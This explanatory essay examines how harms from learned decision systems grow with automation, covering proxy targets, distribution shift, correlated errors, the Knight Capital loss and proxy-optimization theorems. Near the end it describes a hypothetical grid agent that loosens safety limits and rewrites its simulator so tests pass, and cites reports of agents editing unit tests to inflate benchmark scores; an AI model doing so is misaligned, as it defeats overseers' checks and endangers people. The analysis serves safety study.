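# How the harms of automated decisions grow with the breadth of automation

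## What are learned decision systems, and what does breadth of automation mean?

A learned decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about people, using a rule that an algorithm fitted to records of past cases. Banks use such systems to screen borrowers, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, courts to help decide whom to release before trial, and employers to sort job applications. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) include everything from a regression on a few numbers to a large language model that reads text in the broader category of automated decision systems. They report that over 60% of the US population lives in places where courts use a risk assessment tool for pretrial decisions.

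The breadth of automation is how many people, kinds of decision and institutions depend on a learned decision system, and how much the system does without human approval. A flaw in a tool that three clerks consult inconveniences a few people, but the effect of the same flaw in a system that covers a whole country depends partly on the kind of flaw.

### From past loans to a decision

A lender might have records of 50,000 old loans. Each record holds what the lender knew when the borrower applied (income, debts, years in the job, missed bills) and what happened afterwards. An analyst picks one outcome to predict, called the target, which in this case is whether the borrower defaulted within two years. A learning algorithm then searches for the formula that best predicts default from the application data in the old loans. For a new application, the formula gives a score that estimates the chance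 that this person will default. The lender sets a threshold, and the software rejects every application that scores above it.

People make most of the choices in that chain: which records to use, what to predict and where to put the threshold. Only the formula comes from the data. As Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, a threshold of one half is right when both kinds of mistake cost the same, and it has to move when they don't. Suppose a default costs the lender four times the profit it loses by turning away a good borrower. For an applicant with default probability p, approval then costs 4p on average and rejection costs 1 − p, so the lender does better to reject whenever 4p > 1 − p, or p > 1/5. It will turn down people who, by its own estimate, have a 75% chance of repaying. This calculation covers only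 the lender's costs unless somebody adds what a refused loan costs the applicant.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 100 would default if they got the money. The base rate, which is how common the condition is among the people the system checks, is then 10%. The system rejects 70 of those 100, and also 90 of the 900 who would have repaid. The 90 are false positives, cases that the system flags although the condition is absent. The 30 defaulters it approves are false negatives. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases in which the condition is present, here 70 out of 160.

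| Per 1,000 applicants | Lender's own region | New region |
|---|---|---|
| Would default (base rate) | 100 (10%) | 20 (2%) |
| Rejected, would have defaulted | 70 | 14 |
| Rejected, would have repaid (false positives) | 90 | 98 |
| Approved, defaults (false negatives) | 30 | 6 |
| Approved, repays | 810 | 882 |
| Positive predictive value | 44% | 12.5% |

The system in the middle column gets 880 cases right, fewer than the 900 a lender would get right by approving everybody. It still saves the lender money. If a default costs four units and a lost customer costs one, approving everybody would cost 400 units, while the system's 30 missed defaults and 90 lost customers cost 210. The lender will find out about the 30 defaults but not the 90 lost customers, because nobody lends to them and so nobody learns that they would have repaid. With real data, the table's row for lost customers would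 therefore be blank.

The right-hand column shows what happens when the lender sells its system to a bank in a richer region, where only 2% of applicants would default. Even if the system still catches 70% of defaulters and rejects 10% of good borrowers, which is a generous assumption, seven out of eight rejections are now mistakes. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it is now used on. Here the base rate of default changed, but the patterns that predict default can change too. For example, holding three jobs in three years may be a warning sign in a factory town but not in a town where many people work as contractors.

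The developers of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that US courts use in pretrial decisions, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) report in *Against Predictive Optimization* that some places that use the tool have a rate of violent reoffending less than a tenth of the rate in those data, so the detention thresholds are wrong for those places and courts there detain too many people. This problem is probably common, because many agencies lack the data or staff to build their own models and buy them from vendors instead. As Liu and colleagues point out, a vendor's performance figures usually describe some other population.

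### Good predictions of the wrong thing

All the errors so far are failures to predict the target, but a system can also fail when its predictions are excellent. Suppose the analyst doesn't want to wait two years for data and chooses a target that can be measured sooner, such as any late payment in the first six months. Late payment is now a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the lender cares about, getting the money back. Farm workers and fishing crews earn unevenly, and many of them miss a payment in winter but clear the whole debt by autumn. A system that predicts late payment very well will reliably reject these borrowers.

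More data and a better algorithm reduce the first kind of failure. They don't reduce the second, and can make it worse, for reasons covered by the formal theory of proxies. The usual test doesn't reveal the second kind either. Analysts test a model on old loans that they held back from the fitting, but here they compare its scores with the same late-payment records, so the farm workers count as successes.

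Such proxies are common. Wang and colleagues examined eight consequential systems, including a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that is meant to identify maltreatment but predicts placement in foster care or repeated referrals. The online lender Upstart wants to assess creditworthiness but predicts repayment or future salary, and a hospital tool from Optum is meant to assess medical risk but predicts medical costs. Often there is no better record to use. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) assumes that the ideal target is unobservable, and warns that when evaluators grade a model against one proxy as if it were the real target, the result depends heavily on which proxy they picked.

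*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) discusses this problem as "target misalignment". Misalignment here means a gap between what a system is built to optimize or predict and what the people relying on it want. Software can be misaligned in this sense without having intentions of its own, as with the loan formula.

Whether a target fits the goal depends on whose goal is meant. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan discuss this using the hospital tool in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of the textbook. The developers are commonly said to have mistaken cost for a fair measure of need, but the health system may simply have wanted to cut costs. In that case the target matched the goal, and the goal was the problem. Similarly, if a lender just wants to avoid chasing late payers, a better measure won't help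 the farm workers, because the lender is already getting what it wants.

Past decisions can also lead a system to predict the wrong quantity, in a subtler way. Say the lender's staff used to phone shaky borrowers and rearrange their payments, and most of those borrowers repaid. A system fitted to the records will score such people as safe. If the lender then drops the phone calls, they default. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, describe this problem in child welfare, where models fitted to recorded outcomes score families whom services helped as if they had never needed them. The agency needs the expected outcome without intervention, given what it knows about the case, but these models predict the expected outcome under its past practices. The model can instead be fitted only to cases that received no intervention. This works under two strong conditions.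 The data must include everything that influenced both the old decisions and the outcomes, and cases of every type must sometimes have gone without help.

### Where the concern comes from

The idea that a machine might do damage by pursuing a badly stated purpose is older than any of these systems. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) discussed programs that learned to play checkers and could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener worried that the makers of such machines lose sight of how the machines reach their conclusions, and may work it out only after the harm is done. In one example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity goes bankrupt making unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener wrote that if people can't interfere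 once the machine has started, they need to be certain that the purpose they gave it is the one they want.

In that story, the purpose is misstated and nobody steps in. An owner who counted the stock every Friday would have lost only a week's bottles.

Brian Christian, in *The Alignment Problem* (2020), applied the idea to systems already used for résumés, bail, mortgages and medical tests. The book's introduction, as reproduced in the study guide SuperSummary, defines the problem as how to ensure that models capture human norms, understand what people mean and do what they want. It also uses the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, as Wiener had. Christian traced the problem back to Wiener in an interview on the podcast Tech Refactored.

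Scale entered the discussion mainly through *Weapons of Math Destruction*, by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil (2016). The book identifies three features of harmful models (opacity, scale and damage) and argues that scale turns them "from local nuisances into tsunami forces". Its cases are vivid, but they can't settle whether scale makes damage worse, because O'Neil's definition includes both. The book therefore collects models that are both large and damaging, plus a few small ones that might grow, and leaves out large systems that work well.

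### Four kinds of breadth

"Scale" also refers to several things that can change separately. One is the number of people a system reaches. If the lender goes from 1,000 applicants to a million and nothing else changes, 90 wrongful rejections become 90,000. (Calculating how total harm grows with the number of decisions requires a separate formula.) But the error rate can change too, and growth can lower it. One of O'Neil's complaints about the scoring of schoolteachers in Washington, D.C., was that the model judged each teacher on the results of only 25 or 30 pupils, far too few for sound statistics.

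A system can also take on more kinds of decision. Credit scores began with lending, and O'Neil describes how they came to affect whether a person could get an apartment or a job. A mistake that once led to a denied loan can now also lead to a denied apartment. People are also starting to hand over the work of building these systems. Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for settings where past decisions had distorted the recorded outcomes. Without a hint, none of the six models tested in August 2026 corrected for this in the child-welfare and healthcare tasks. Five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare ones. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses and 40% of their healthcare ones, the explanation acknowledged that past decisions affect outcomes, but the code did not deal with it adequately.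 When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99–100% of responses made the correction properly, so the models could write it but mostly didn't unless the prompt called for it. Human analysts may not catch the omission. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favor.

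Breadth also depends on how many institutions share a system. If only one bank in town uses the loan software, the 90 good borrowers it rejects can try another bank, but if every bank uses it, the same 90 people may be rejected everywhere. O'Neil found that at least 24 US states used the same questionnaire, the LSI-R, to predict reoffending. Rhode Island used the scores to choose prisoners for programs to reduce reoffending, while judges in Idaho and Colorado used them to guide sentences. The same scoring error could therefore place someone in a program in one state and lengthen a prison term in another.

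The last kind of breadth is authority, meaning how far the system acts without anyone's approval. Wang and colleagues cite Upstart's claim that about three quarters of its loans are fully automated, and a claim about the life-insurance system Velogica that human underwriters handle fewer than 5% of applications. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, describe a large trial in which software suggested job programs for unemployed people and caseworkers largely ignored the suggestions. A tool that everybody ignores can do little harm or good, however many people it scores. Formal authority isn't a perfect guide, though, because an official who approves whatever the software recommends gives it nearly as much control as one who doesn't review its decisions at all.

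### What rule-based software can teach

None of these four kinds of breadth depends on learning, since rule-based software, which follows rules that people wrote, can have all of them. The lender's program might, for example, reject everyone with an income under $20,000. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes this form of automation from two that use data, both of which are learned systems. One imitates human judgments, as when an algorithm fits a formula to the loan officers' past approvals and rejections. The other predicts an outcome, such as repayment.

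Rule-based software has produced some of the worst failures on record. Over about twenty years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud on evidence from Horizon, the Post Office's flawed computer system. In a smaller case, an assessor for a US program that decided who would get a state-paid caregiver entered "none" in the field for foot problems because the applicant was an amputee. A caseworker with any discretion would have seen that this was absurd, but the form had no place to note the problem.

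Failures like these are good evidence about what happens when many offices run the same faulty program, when software can't take account of a fact its designers didn't foresee, and when people have nobody to appeal to. They are weaker evidence about proxies and distribution shift. Written rules can fail in those ways too, but someone can read the rule and dispute it. The farm workers would have to discover that a formula fitted to 50,000 old loans had lowered their scores because they were paid in the summer.

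## How does total harm grow as more decisions are automated?

Wrongful rejections grow in step with the number of applicants only if nothing else changes as a system spreads, and usually something does. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the harm into three factors, any of which might change:

Expected loss per decision = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

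P(F) is the probability that the system fails on a given case, for example by scoring a reliable borrower as a bad risk. P(H | F, A) is the probability that such a failure leads to harm at automation level A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average loss when harm occurs. Multiplying these three terms by the number of decisions, N, gives the expected total loss.

Discussions of accuracy tend to leave out the middle factor. Srivastava and Sah assume that a failure does harm if and only if someone or something acts on it. The factor then equals the share of failures that reach a real decision. A bank could estimate it by adding known errors to its queue and counting how many reach a decision. The scale for A uses the worst of three things: how much the system decides alone, how hard it is to override, and how slowly people notice a failure. So a system scores high if the bank discovers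 the system's mistakes only once a year, even if a loan officer signs every decision.

In one worked example, a bank handles 1,000 loan applications a month, the system fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With almost no human oversight, 85% of failures get through. The expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 per decision, or $1,275,000 a month. If staff review the larger approvals and only 15% of failures get through, the loss drops to $225 per decision, or $225,000 a month. At a million applications a month, the difference would be $1.05 billion a month.

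Srivastava and Sah chose the 85% and 15% figures for illustration, so their example is not evidence that review works that well. Testing that would require experiments on human reviewers. The $50,000 consists of fines, legal costs and damage to the bank's reputation, and staff review only approvals, so the example barely counts the harm to good borrowers whom the system turns down.

### When the last cases are the hard ones

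The formula also requires the assumption that P(F) is the same at every level of automation. Srivastava and Sah think this is plausible where one team builds the model and another decides how to use it. They accept that P(F) could instead fall as automation increases, because a firm may test a system more thoroughly before letting it run unsupervised, or rise, because a system that handles more cases may encounter more unusual ones.

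Errors can grow faster than the number of automated decisions because few organizations choose at random which cases to automate. They let the system handle the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to staff. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports results for a small language model on 1,218 test questions. The 427 most confident answers contained no errors, and the most confident 975, or 80%, contained 25, an error rate of 2.6%. Accepting every answer raised the rate to 7.3%, or about 89 errors, so about 64 of them were among the 243 least confident answers. An organization that went from automating 80% of these questions to automating all of them would have the model answer a quarter more questions and get about 3.6 times as many wrong answers from it. This is one model on one task, but errors should grow in a similar way wherever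 a system's more confident answers are more likely to be correct.

A failure rate that changes with automation adds a term to the formula. Let f be the failure rate among automated cases, h the share of failures that get through, and S the average loss. As A rises, the loss per decision changes at the rate S × (f × h′ + h × f′), where h′ and f′ are the rates at which h and f change with A. Srivastava and Sah's formula includes only the first part, f × h′, so it understates the added loss from automating the last cases if f also rises.

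Assuming that harm grows in proportion to the number of automated decisions overstates the harm from automating the first ones. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reviews systems that sort chest X-rays without a radiologist. On average, the systems automated 42.3% of the scans, with a sensitivity (the share of abnormal scans they caught) of 97.8%. Hospitals can adjust the threshold to miss less disease at the expense of more false alarms, or the reverse. A hospital that automates the easiest 40% of its scans probably takes on much less than 40% of the risk of automating all of them.

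That depends on what happens to the other 60%. *READY or Not* (2026) points out, in discussing how companies deploy AI agents, that the share of cases a system passes to people doesn't determine whether the arrangement is acceptable, because those people make mistakes too. If the hospital responds by employing fewer radiologists, the ones who remain will spend all day on difficult scans.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

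So far each decision stands alone. But a faulty system usually keeps making the same mistake until somebody stops it, and the harm then depends on time:

Total harm = decisions per minute × error rate × cost per error × minutes until someone stops the system

An unusually well-documented example is the 2012 case of the brokerage Knight Capital. Its software was rule-based, so the case is relevant here only to speed and control.

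On August 1 Knight began using new code to route customers' orders to the stock exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains what went wrong. A technician had copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting in the new code happened to switch it on. The old function no longer kept count of the shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders to the exchanges after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades.

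Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. The main monitoring tool relied on a person watching it who already knew the limits. Knight then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which switched on the old function there too.

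Knight Capital (2012) announced a loss of about $440 million the next day, and later reported $461.1 million, including related costs, in its third-quarter results. Popper (2012) calculated in the *New York Times* that Knight lost about $10 million a minute. At that rate, a shutdown after five minutes would have limited the loss to around $50 million. The loss might have been even smaller, because the bad fix came partway through and Knight's trades were moving the market. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

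Srivastava and Sah illustrate their formula with Knight, but they work backwards from the loss. They assume a 0.9 chance that a failure causes harm and a maximum loss of $500 million, set the expected loss equal to the $440 million Knight actually lost, and solve for P(F), the probability of failure. The answer is 0.98, which they read as a near-certainty of failure each time Knight installed new software. But Knight lost the $440 million on one day, and an expected loss is an average that includes the days when nothing goes wrong. The same method would find a high probability of failure behind almost any disaster. The result also depends heavily on the $500 million maximum, which they don't derive. With a maximum of $1 billion, P(F) drops to 0.49.

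The SEC's order mentions an earlier accident that casts doubt on using a single figure for severity. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks kept using data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million, about a sixtieth of the later loss. Srivastava and Sah estimate that stronger oversight would have cut the expected loss to $74 million and better testing to $45 million, but both figures depend on the same guesses. They acknowledge that heavy automation may have discouraged testing at Knight, which would violate their own assumption. They leave the empirical work to others and estimate that it would take a database of more than 500 incidents. Until that database exists, the formula can help organize the factors that contribute to harm, but it can't be used to estimate how steeply harm rises with automation.

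### The same average with a wider spread

The formula gives an average, and two systems with the same average can have very different worst years because of correlated errors. These errors tend to occur together because the decisions share a model, data or a flaw.

Suppose a system makes N decisions, each with probability p of being wrong. The expected number of errors is Np, whether or not the errors are related. Their spread is another matter. Score each decision 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, so that its variance is p(1 − p). If r is the correlation between any two decisions, their covariance is rp(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances:

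Variance of total errors = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) derive the same expression for AI agents that compete for a limited resource. With a million decisions a year and an error rate of 2%, the mean is 20,000 errors a year. If r is 0, the standard deviation is 140, and a year with 21,000 errors would be extremely unlikely. If r is 0.01, the standard deviation is about 14,000. A correlation that small would be hard to notice in any pair of decisions, but it greatly increases the standard deviation because there are about 500 billion pairs.

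An occasional bad year can produce a correlation of 0.01. Suppose the system makes about 15,300 errors in nine years out of ten and 62,000 in the tenth, when an update goes wrong or the population changes. The average is still 20,000. Within any one year the errors may be independent of each other, and the correlation arises only because nobody knows in advance which kind of year it will be.

The same million decisions could instead be split evenly among 1,000 loan officers, each as erratic as the software but independently of the others. Some officers would have a bad year while most wouldn't, so the standard deviation of the total number of errors would fall from 14,000 to about 460. Replacing these officers with one system would leave the expected number of errors unchanged but make the total about 30 times as variable. Real loan officers share manuals, training and prejudices, so their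 errors are correlated too, and the true difference must be smaller.

In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), who work for the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, simulated several situations with real data. They found that correlated errors were widespread, particularly between models that share algorithms, training data or a foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which developers build others).

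Buying from a different supplier may not help much. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's behavior that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what was left. More capable models resembled each other more, and having the same provider made no significant difference. Averaging more models couldn't reduce the variance below 0.010, about half the 0.021 of a single model. (The variance of the average is the formula above divided by N², which approaches r times the variance of a single model as N grows.) The 21 pairs in the analysis come from only seven models, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. The finding fits a warning from Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that Rosanes (2026) reports in *Switching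 AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*.

Insurers depend on losses not all arriving at the same time. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how one defect in a widely used model could produce claims from 1,000 or 10,000 policyholders at once. An insurer can spread the cost of 10,000 unrelated accidents, but these claims would in effect be a single very large loss. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage followed this pattern with conventional software. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Insurers want these exclusions partly because AI losses could be correlated, but they also can't see how their clients use AI. They have little idea what a typical claim costs, because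 losses have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars for an airline's chatbot to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

### When appeals outrun the people who hear them

The harm from an error often depends on how many other errors there are at the time, because people can correct only so many mistakes a year. When it does, the average number of errors is not enough to judge the total harm, and the nine better years may not offset the bad one.

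Suppose an appeals office can handle 22,000 cases a year and everyone the system has wronged appeals. If errors are independent, the office receives about 20,000 appeals each year, give or take a few hundred, and can always handle them. If errors instead cluster so that one year in ten is bad, the office has room for about 6,700 more appeals in each good year, but in the bad year it receives 62,000 and ends up with a backlog of 40,000. Clearing the backlog takes six more good years, and the waiting adds up to about 120,000 person-years.

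The system has made no more errors over the decade than one with independent errors. But if the appeals concern disability payments, many of those people will have spent their savings or lost their homes before anyone reads their file. So when delay makes an error worse, correlation raises the average harm as well as its spread. Correlation matters much less if the office can hire quickly, or if a refund with interest leaves people no worse off.

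Mori and Johnson had groups of three or four language models repeatedly choose whether to request a unit of a scarce resource with a fixed supply. Requests exceeded the supply in 72.5% of rounds with larger models and 53.8% with smaller ones. In the game with four players and two units, independent coin flips would have exceeded it in 31.25% of rounds. Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to shared reasoning, but models that ask too often would also cause them, and the runs with large and small models differed in more than model size.

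### Faster or slower than volume

Total harm grows in proportion to the number of decisions when the new cases are like the old ones, the error rate and the share of errors that go uncaught stay the same, and each error does the same harm regardless of how many others occur. This also requires people to check for faults on a fixed schedule. If a flaw affects 2% of decisions and the operator checks once a year, it can cause up to 20,000 errors in a system that makes a million decisions a year, and up to 2 million in one that makes 100 million.

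Harm grows faster than that when expansion brings in harder cases or more appeals than the appeals office can handle, or when the same errors fall on the same people, as can happen if many employers screen applicants with one tool. It can also grow faster because a system performs well. The advisory scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, ESRB (2025), warns that good results lead people to trust AI too much, which hinders oversight. In the bank example, suppose the failure rate halves from 3% to 1.5%, but the staff are so impressed that they stop checking, and 85% of failures get through instead of 15%. The share of decisions that do harm nearly triples, from 0.45% to about 1.3%.

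Whether more automation increases or reduces harm sometimes depends on whether the information the systems share is correct. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which language models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When the models had accurate information, the price moved closer to the asset's true value as their share of traders rose. In another version, every model received eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. The gap between price and true value then widened as the models' share rose, reaching five to seven times the baseline. Because the comments also told the models to trade on the lower figure, the experiment measures how much damage a shared falsehood can do, but not how often real trading systems would all accept one.

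Harm can grow more slowly than volume when errors themselves lead to discovery. Suppose two systems each get 2% of decisions wrong, one making a million decisions a year and the other 100 million. If one wronged person in 100 complains and the operator investigates after 50 complaints, each system will have made about 5,000 errors by then. The smaller system takes three months to reach that point, and the larger takes about a day. Errors then continue until staff agree on the cause and switch the system off. If this takes a month, the smaller system makes about 6,700 errors in all and the larger about 172,000, so a hundredfold increase in volume multiplies the harm by 26. If it takes an hour, the two totals are almost the same.

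An engineer who finds a flaw in shared software can also correct it once for every office that uses it, whereas 1,000 offices with different bad habits each need their own investigation. Larger systems therefore justify spending more on finding flaws. But a bad repair can spread just as widely, as it did to Knight's other seven servers.

All of this requires somebody to notice the flaw, but borrowers whom a lender wrongly rejects rarely know that the decision was a mistake. The lender may never receive the fiftieth complaint, in which case the flaw remains for as long as the software is in use.

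## Why can optimizing an incomplete measure make things worse?

Better software reduces errors and malfunctions, but it can increase the damage from a badly chosen target. A system that keeps getting better at raising an incomplete measure can help people at first and harm them later, even when the software works correctly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) derives conditions under which this must happen.

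### Ten staff and two jobs

Suppose a lender has the budget for ten staff. At the start, two people process applications, two hear complaints, and six posts are empty. Let x1 be the number who process applications and x2 the number who hear complaints, and suppose the true value of the arrangement is

U = ln x1 + ln x2, with x1 + x2 ≤ 10

Because of the logarithms, each extra person in a job adds less than the one before, and leaving either job with almost no one in it is disastrous. Good complaints work is hard to measure, so the managers set a scheduling system to maximize x1 alone.

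| Processing applications (x1, the proxy) | Hearing complaints (x2) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.30 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 1.56 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The system fills the six empty posts first, which takes no one away from complaints and doubles utility. After that the budget is used up, and every further increase in x1 reduces x2. Utility is back at its starting level when x1 reaches about 9.58. At (9.9, 0.1), one person hears complaints for half a day a week, and utility is about zero. It then falls without limit as x2 approaches zero. The number the managers see rises throughout. The best split, five and five, would have given a utility of 3.22.

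The general model has the same parts. A state of the world is a list of L attributes, and true utility rises with each of them. A resource constraint limits how much of everything is possible at once, and each attribute has a floor below which it can't go. The proxy depends on only J of the attributes, with J less than L. The system may take any route, provided that it eventually pushes the proxy as high as it will go. (The early rise in the table is therefore not guaranteed, since the system could have begun by moving the complaints staff.)

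If the system settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy omits must be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes, so the state wouldn't be final.

That may be harmless. If utility were x1 + 2·x2 and the proxy counted only x2, putting everyone on complaints would be the best plan anyway. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem rules out such cases with a condition called compactness, which loosely means that a big enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad. If this condition holds and at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimizing the proxy indefinitely pushes true utility below any given level. If it fails, a system can push at least one incomplete proxy to the limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

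### How much depends on the floor

The result depends heavily on the floor. If the lender had a rule that at least one person always hears complaints, the system would stop at (9, 1), where utility is 2.20, still higher than at the start. For this reason, the philosopher Sven Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem shows only what would happen if floors were low, which they might not be. Neth also points out that compactness excludes any utility function with a worst possible level, although a bad proxy can do damage in those cases too.

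Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Under this condition, fully optimizing the proxy always leaves things worse than they were at the start. Actual Balance is easier to apply because it requires only comparing states, without exact utilities. The lender's managers could ask whether they would be worse off than now if nobody heard complaints, however many applications they processed. Neither condition shows how soon the decline starts.

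Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a site that recommends content. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. When the system optimizes only revenue and engagement quality, total utility rises, levels off and then drops below where it started. The damage is limited in this example. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, the site ends up with about 7.1 of each and no diversity or community well-being, for a total utility of 14.1, compared with 20 for the best balance.

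### Goodhart's law

Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when authorities use them for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with it and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

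*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for favorable noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. In the extremal variant, selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when the wind is stronger than an instrument can measure. In the causal variant, somebody acts on the measure in a way that breaks the link between the measure and the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which good answers tend to be long because they are informative, so selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. The adversarial variant involves another party with its own aims. The standard example,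 possibly a legend, is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

The staffing model contains no noise and nobody who games the measure, so it leaves out the regressional and adversarial variants and combines the other two. Someone who studied only offices with empty posts would find that more processing staff always came with better results. That relationship reverses once the budget is spent, and the system's reallocation of staff takes the office past that point.

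### How small a mistake is enough?

The lender's proxy omits half of what matters. Two papers from 2026 examine how accurate an objective must be before a powerful system can safely optimize it.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) suppose that a system's values are guaranteed to match human values in nearly every state of the world. They prove that if the number of states is finite and none is perfect, allowing any mismatch at all also allows a catastrophic proxy, a measure that leads to the worst state when fully optimized. In their example, a railway junction has two switches and so four settings. People rate three of the settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and rate the fourth, which makes two trains crash, 0. A system that agrees about the first three but rates the crash 1 will choose the crash. Twenty switches have about a million settings,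 and a single wrong rating among them could still lead the system to choose a crash. In a continuous world, catastrophic proxies exist however strict the required match is. Such a proxy can match human values almost everywhere except for a narrow spike at the worst point.

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that this construction is "not particularly natural" and that they prove only that such proxies exist, without estimating how likely training is to produce one. This is a big gap, because a spike at exactly the worst point looks more like sabotage than measurement error.

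More ordinary mistakes can also be serious. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that gets a large reward, M, for reaching its real goal but then has to spend a long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy also gives M/20 for being in an intermediate state on the way to the goal, the agent gets the most reward by staying in that state and never pursuing the goal.

Cross and colleagues show that a proxy that includes every attribute can still lead to poor results if it weighs them wrongly. If the lender's system maximizes 99 ln x1 + ln x2, it counts both jobs but ends at (9.9, 0.1), where true utility is about zero. With weights of 3 and 1, it would end at (7.5, 2.5) with a utility of 2.93, which is better than anything in the table. The harm depends on the size of the error, so a theorem about the worst proxy that passes a test doesn't establish how bad a typical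 one is.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a safe objective must contain. They consider objectives that score outcomes and ignore the actions that led to them. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold. The threshold lies between the result of acting with no information, which is useless but mostly harmless, and the much worse result of competently pursuing an unrelated objective. Their bound has the form

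Bits of information about human preferences ≥ D / p

D measures the distance between the safety threshold and the result of pursuing an unrelated objective. The other term, p, is a capable system's best average chance of bringing about any particular outcome. In a complicated world, p is tiny because circumstances make most exact outcomes unattainable. The objective therefore has to cover a huge number of alternatives.

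Whether the bound is prohibitive depends on the numbers. With a threshold of 0.5 and a value of 0.01 for the unrelated objective, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer must supply at least 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes, which is not much data. Marklund and colleagues estimate millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent because they assume that specifying a single outcome takes terabytes. But identifying some safe outcome takes that much only if safe outcomes are extremely rare, and nobody has measured how rare they are. The basic theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows perfect generalization within groups of outcomes, but Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be very large.

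Under Marklund and colleagues' conditions, the danger comes from the agent's competence. They describe an agent that maintains the software of an energy grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. A clumsy agent would struggle to get any change accepted, but a very capable one loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. They compare this to recent reports of agents that modify unit tests to improve their benchmark scores. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treated this kind of proxy manipulation as beyond the abilities of the models in its experiments.

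### Systems that only rank people

The systems in these proofs search for actions, but a credit score only sorts people who have already applied. The score can't move staff or rewrite a simulator. Marklund and colleagues do not settle when a model is safe if developers train it, freeze it and then deploy it.

Ranking can still go wrong, because the regressional and extremal variants require only a threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi study how the average true value of cases scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If true value and measurement error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, this average rises about half as fast as the threshold. They call this benign because stricter selection still finds better cases, although the scores become almost useless for ranking the selected cases.

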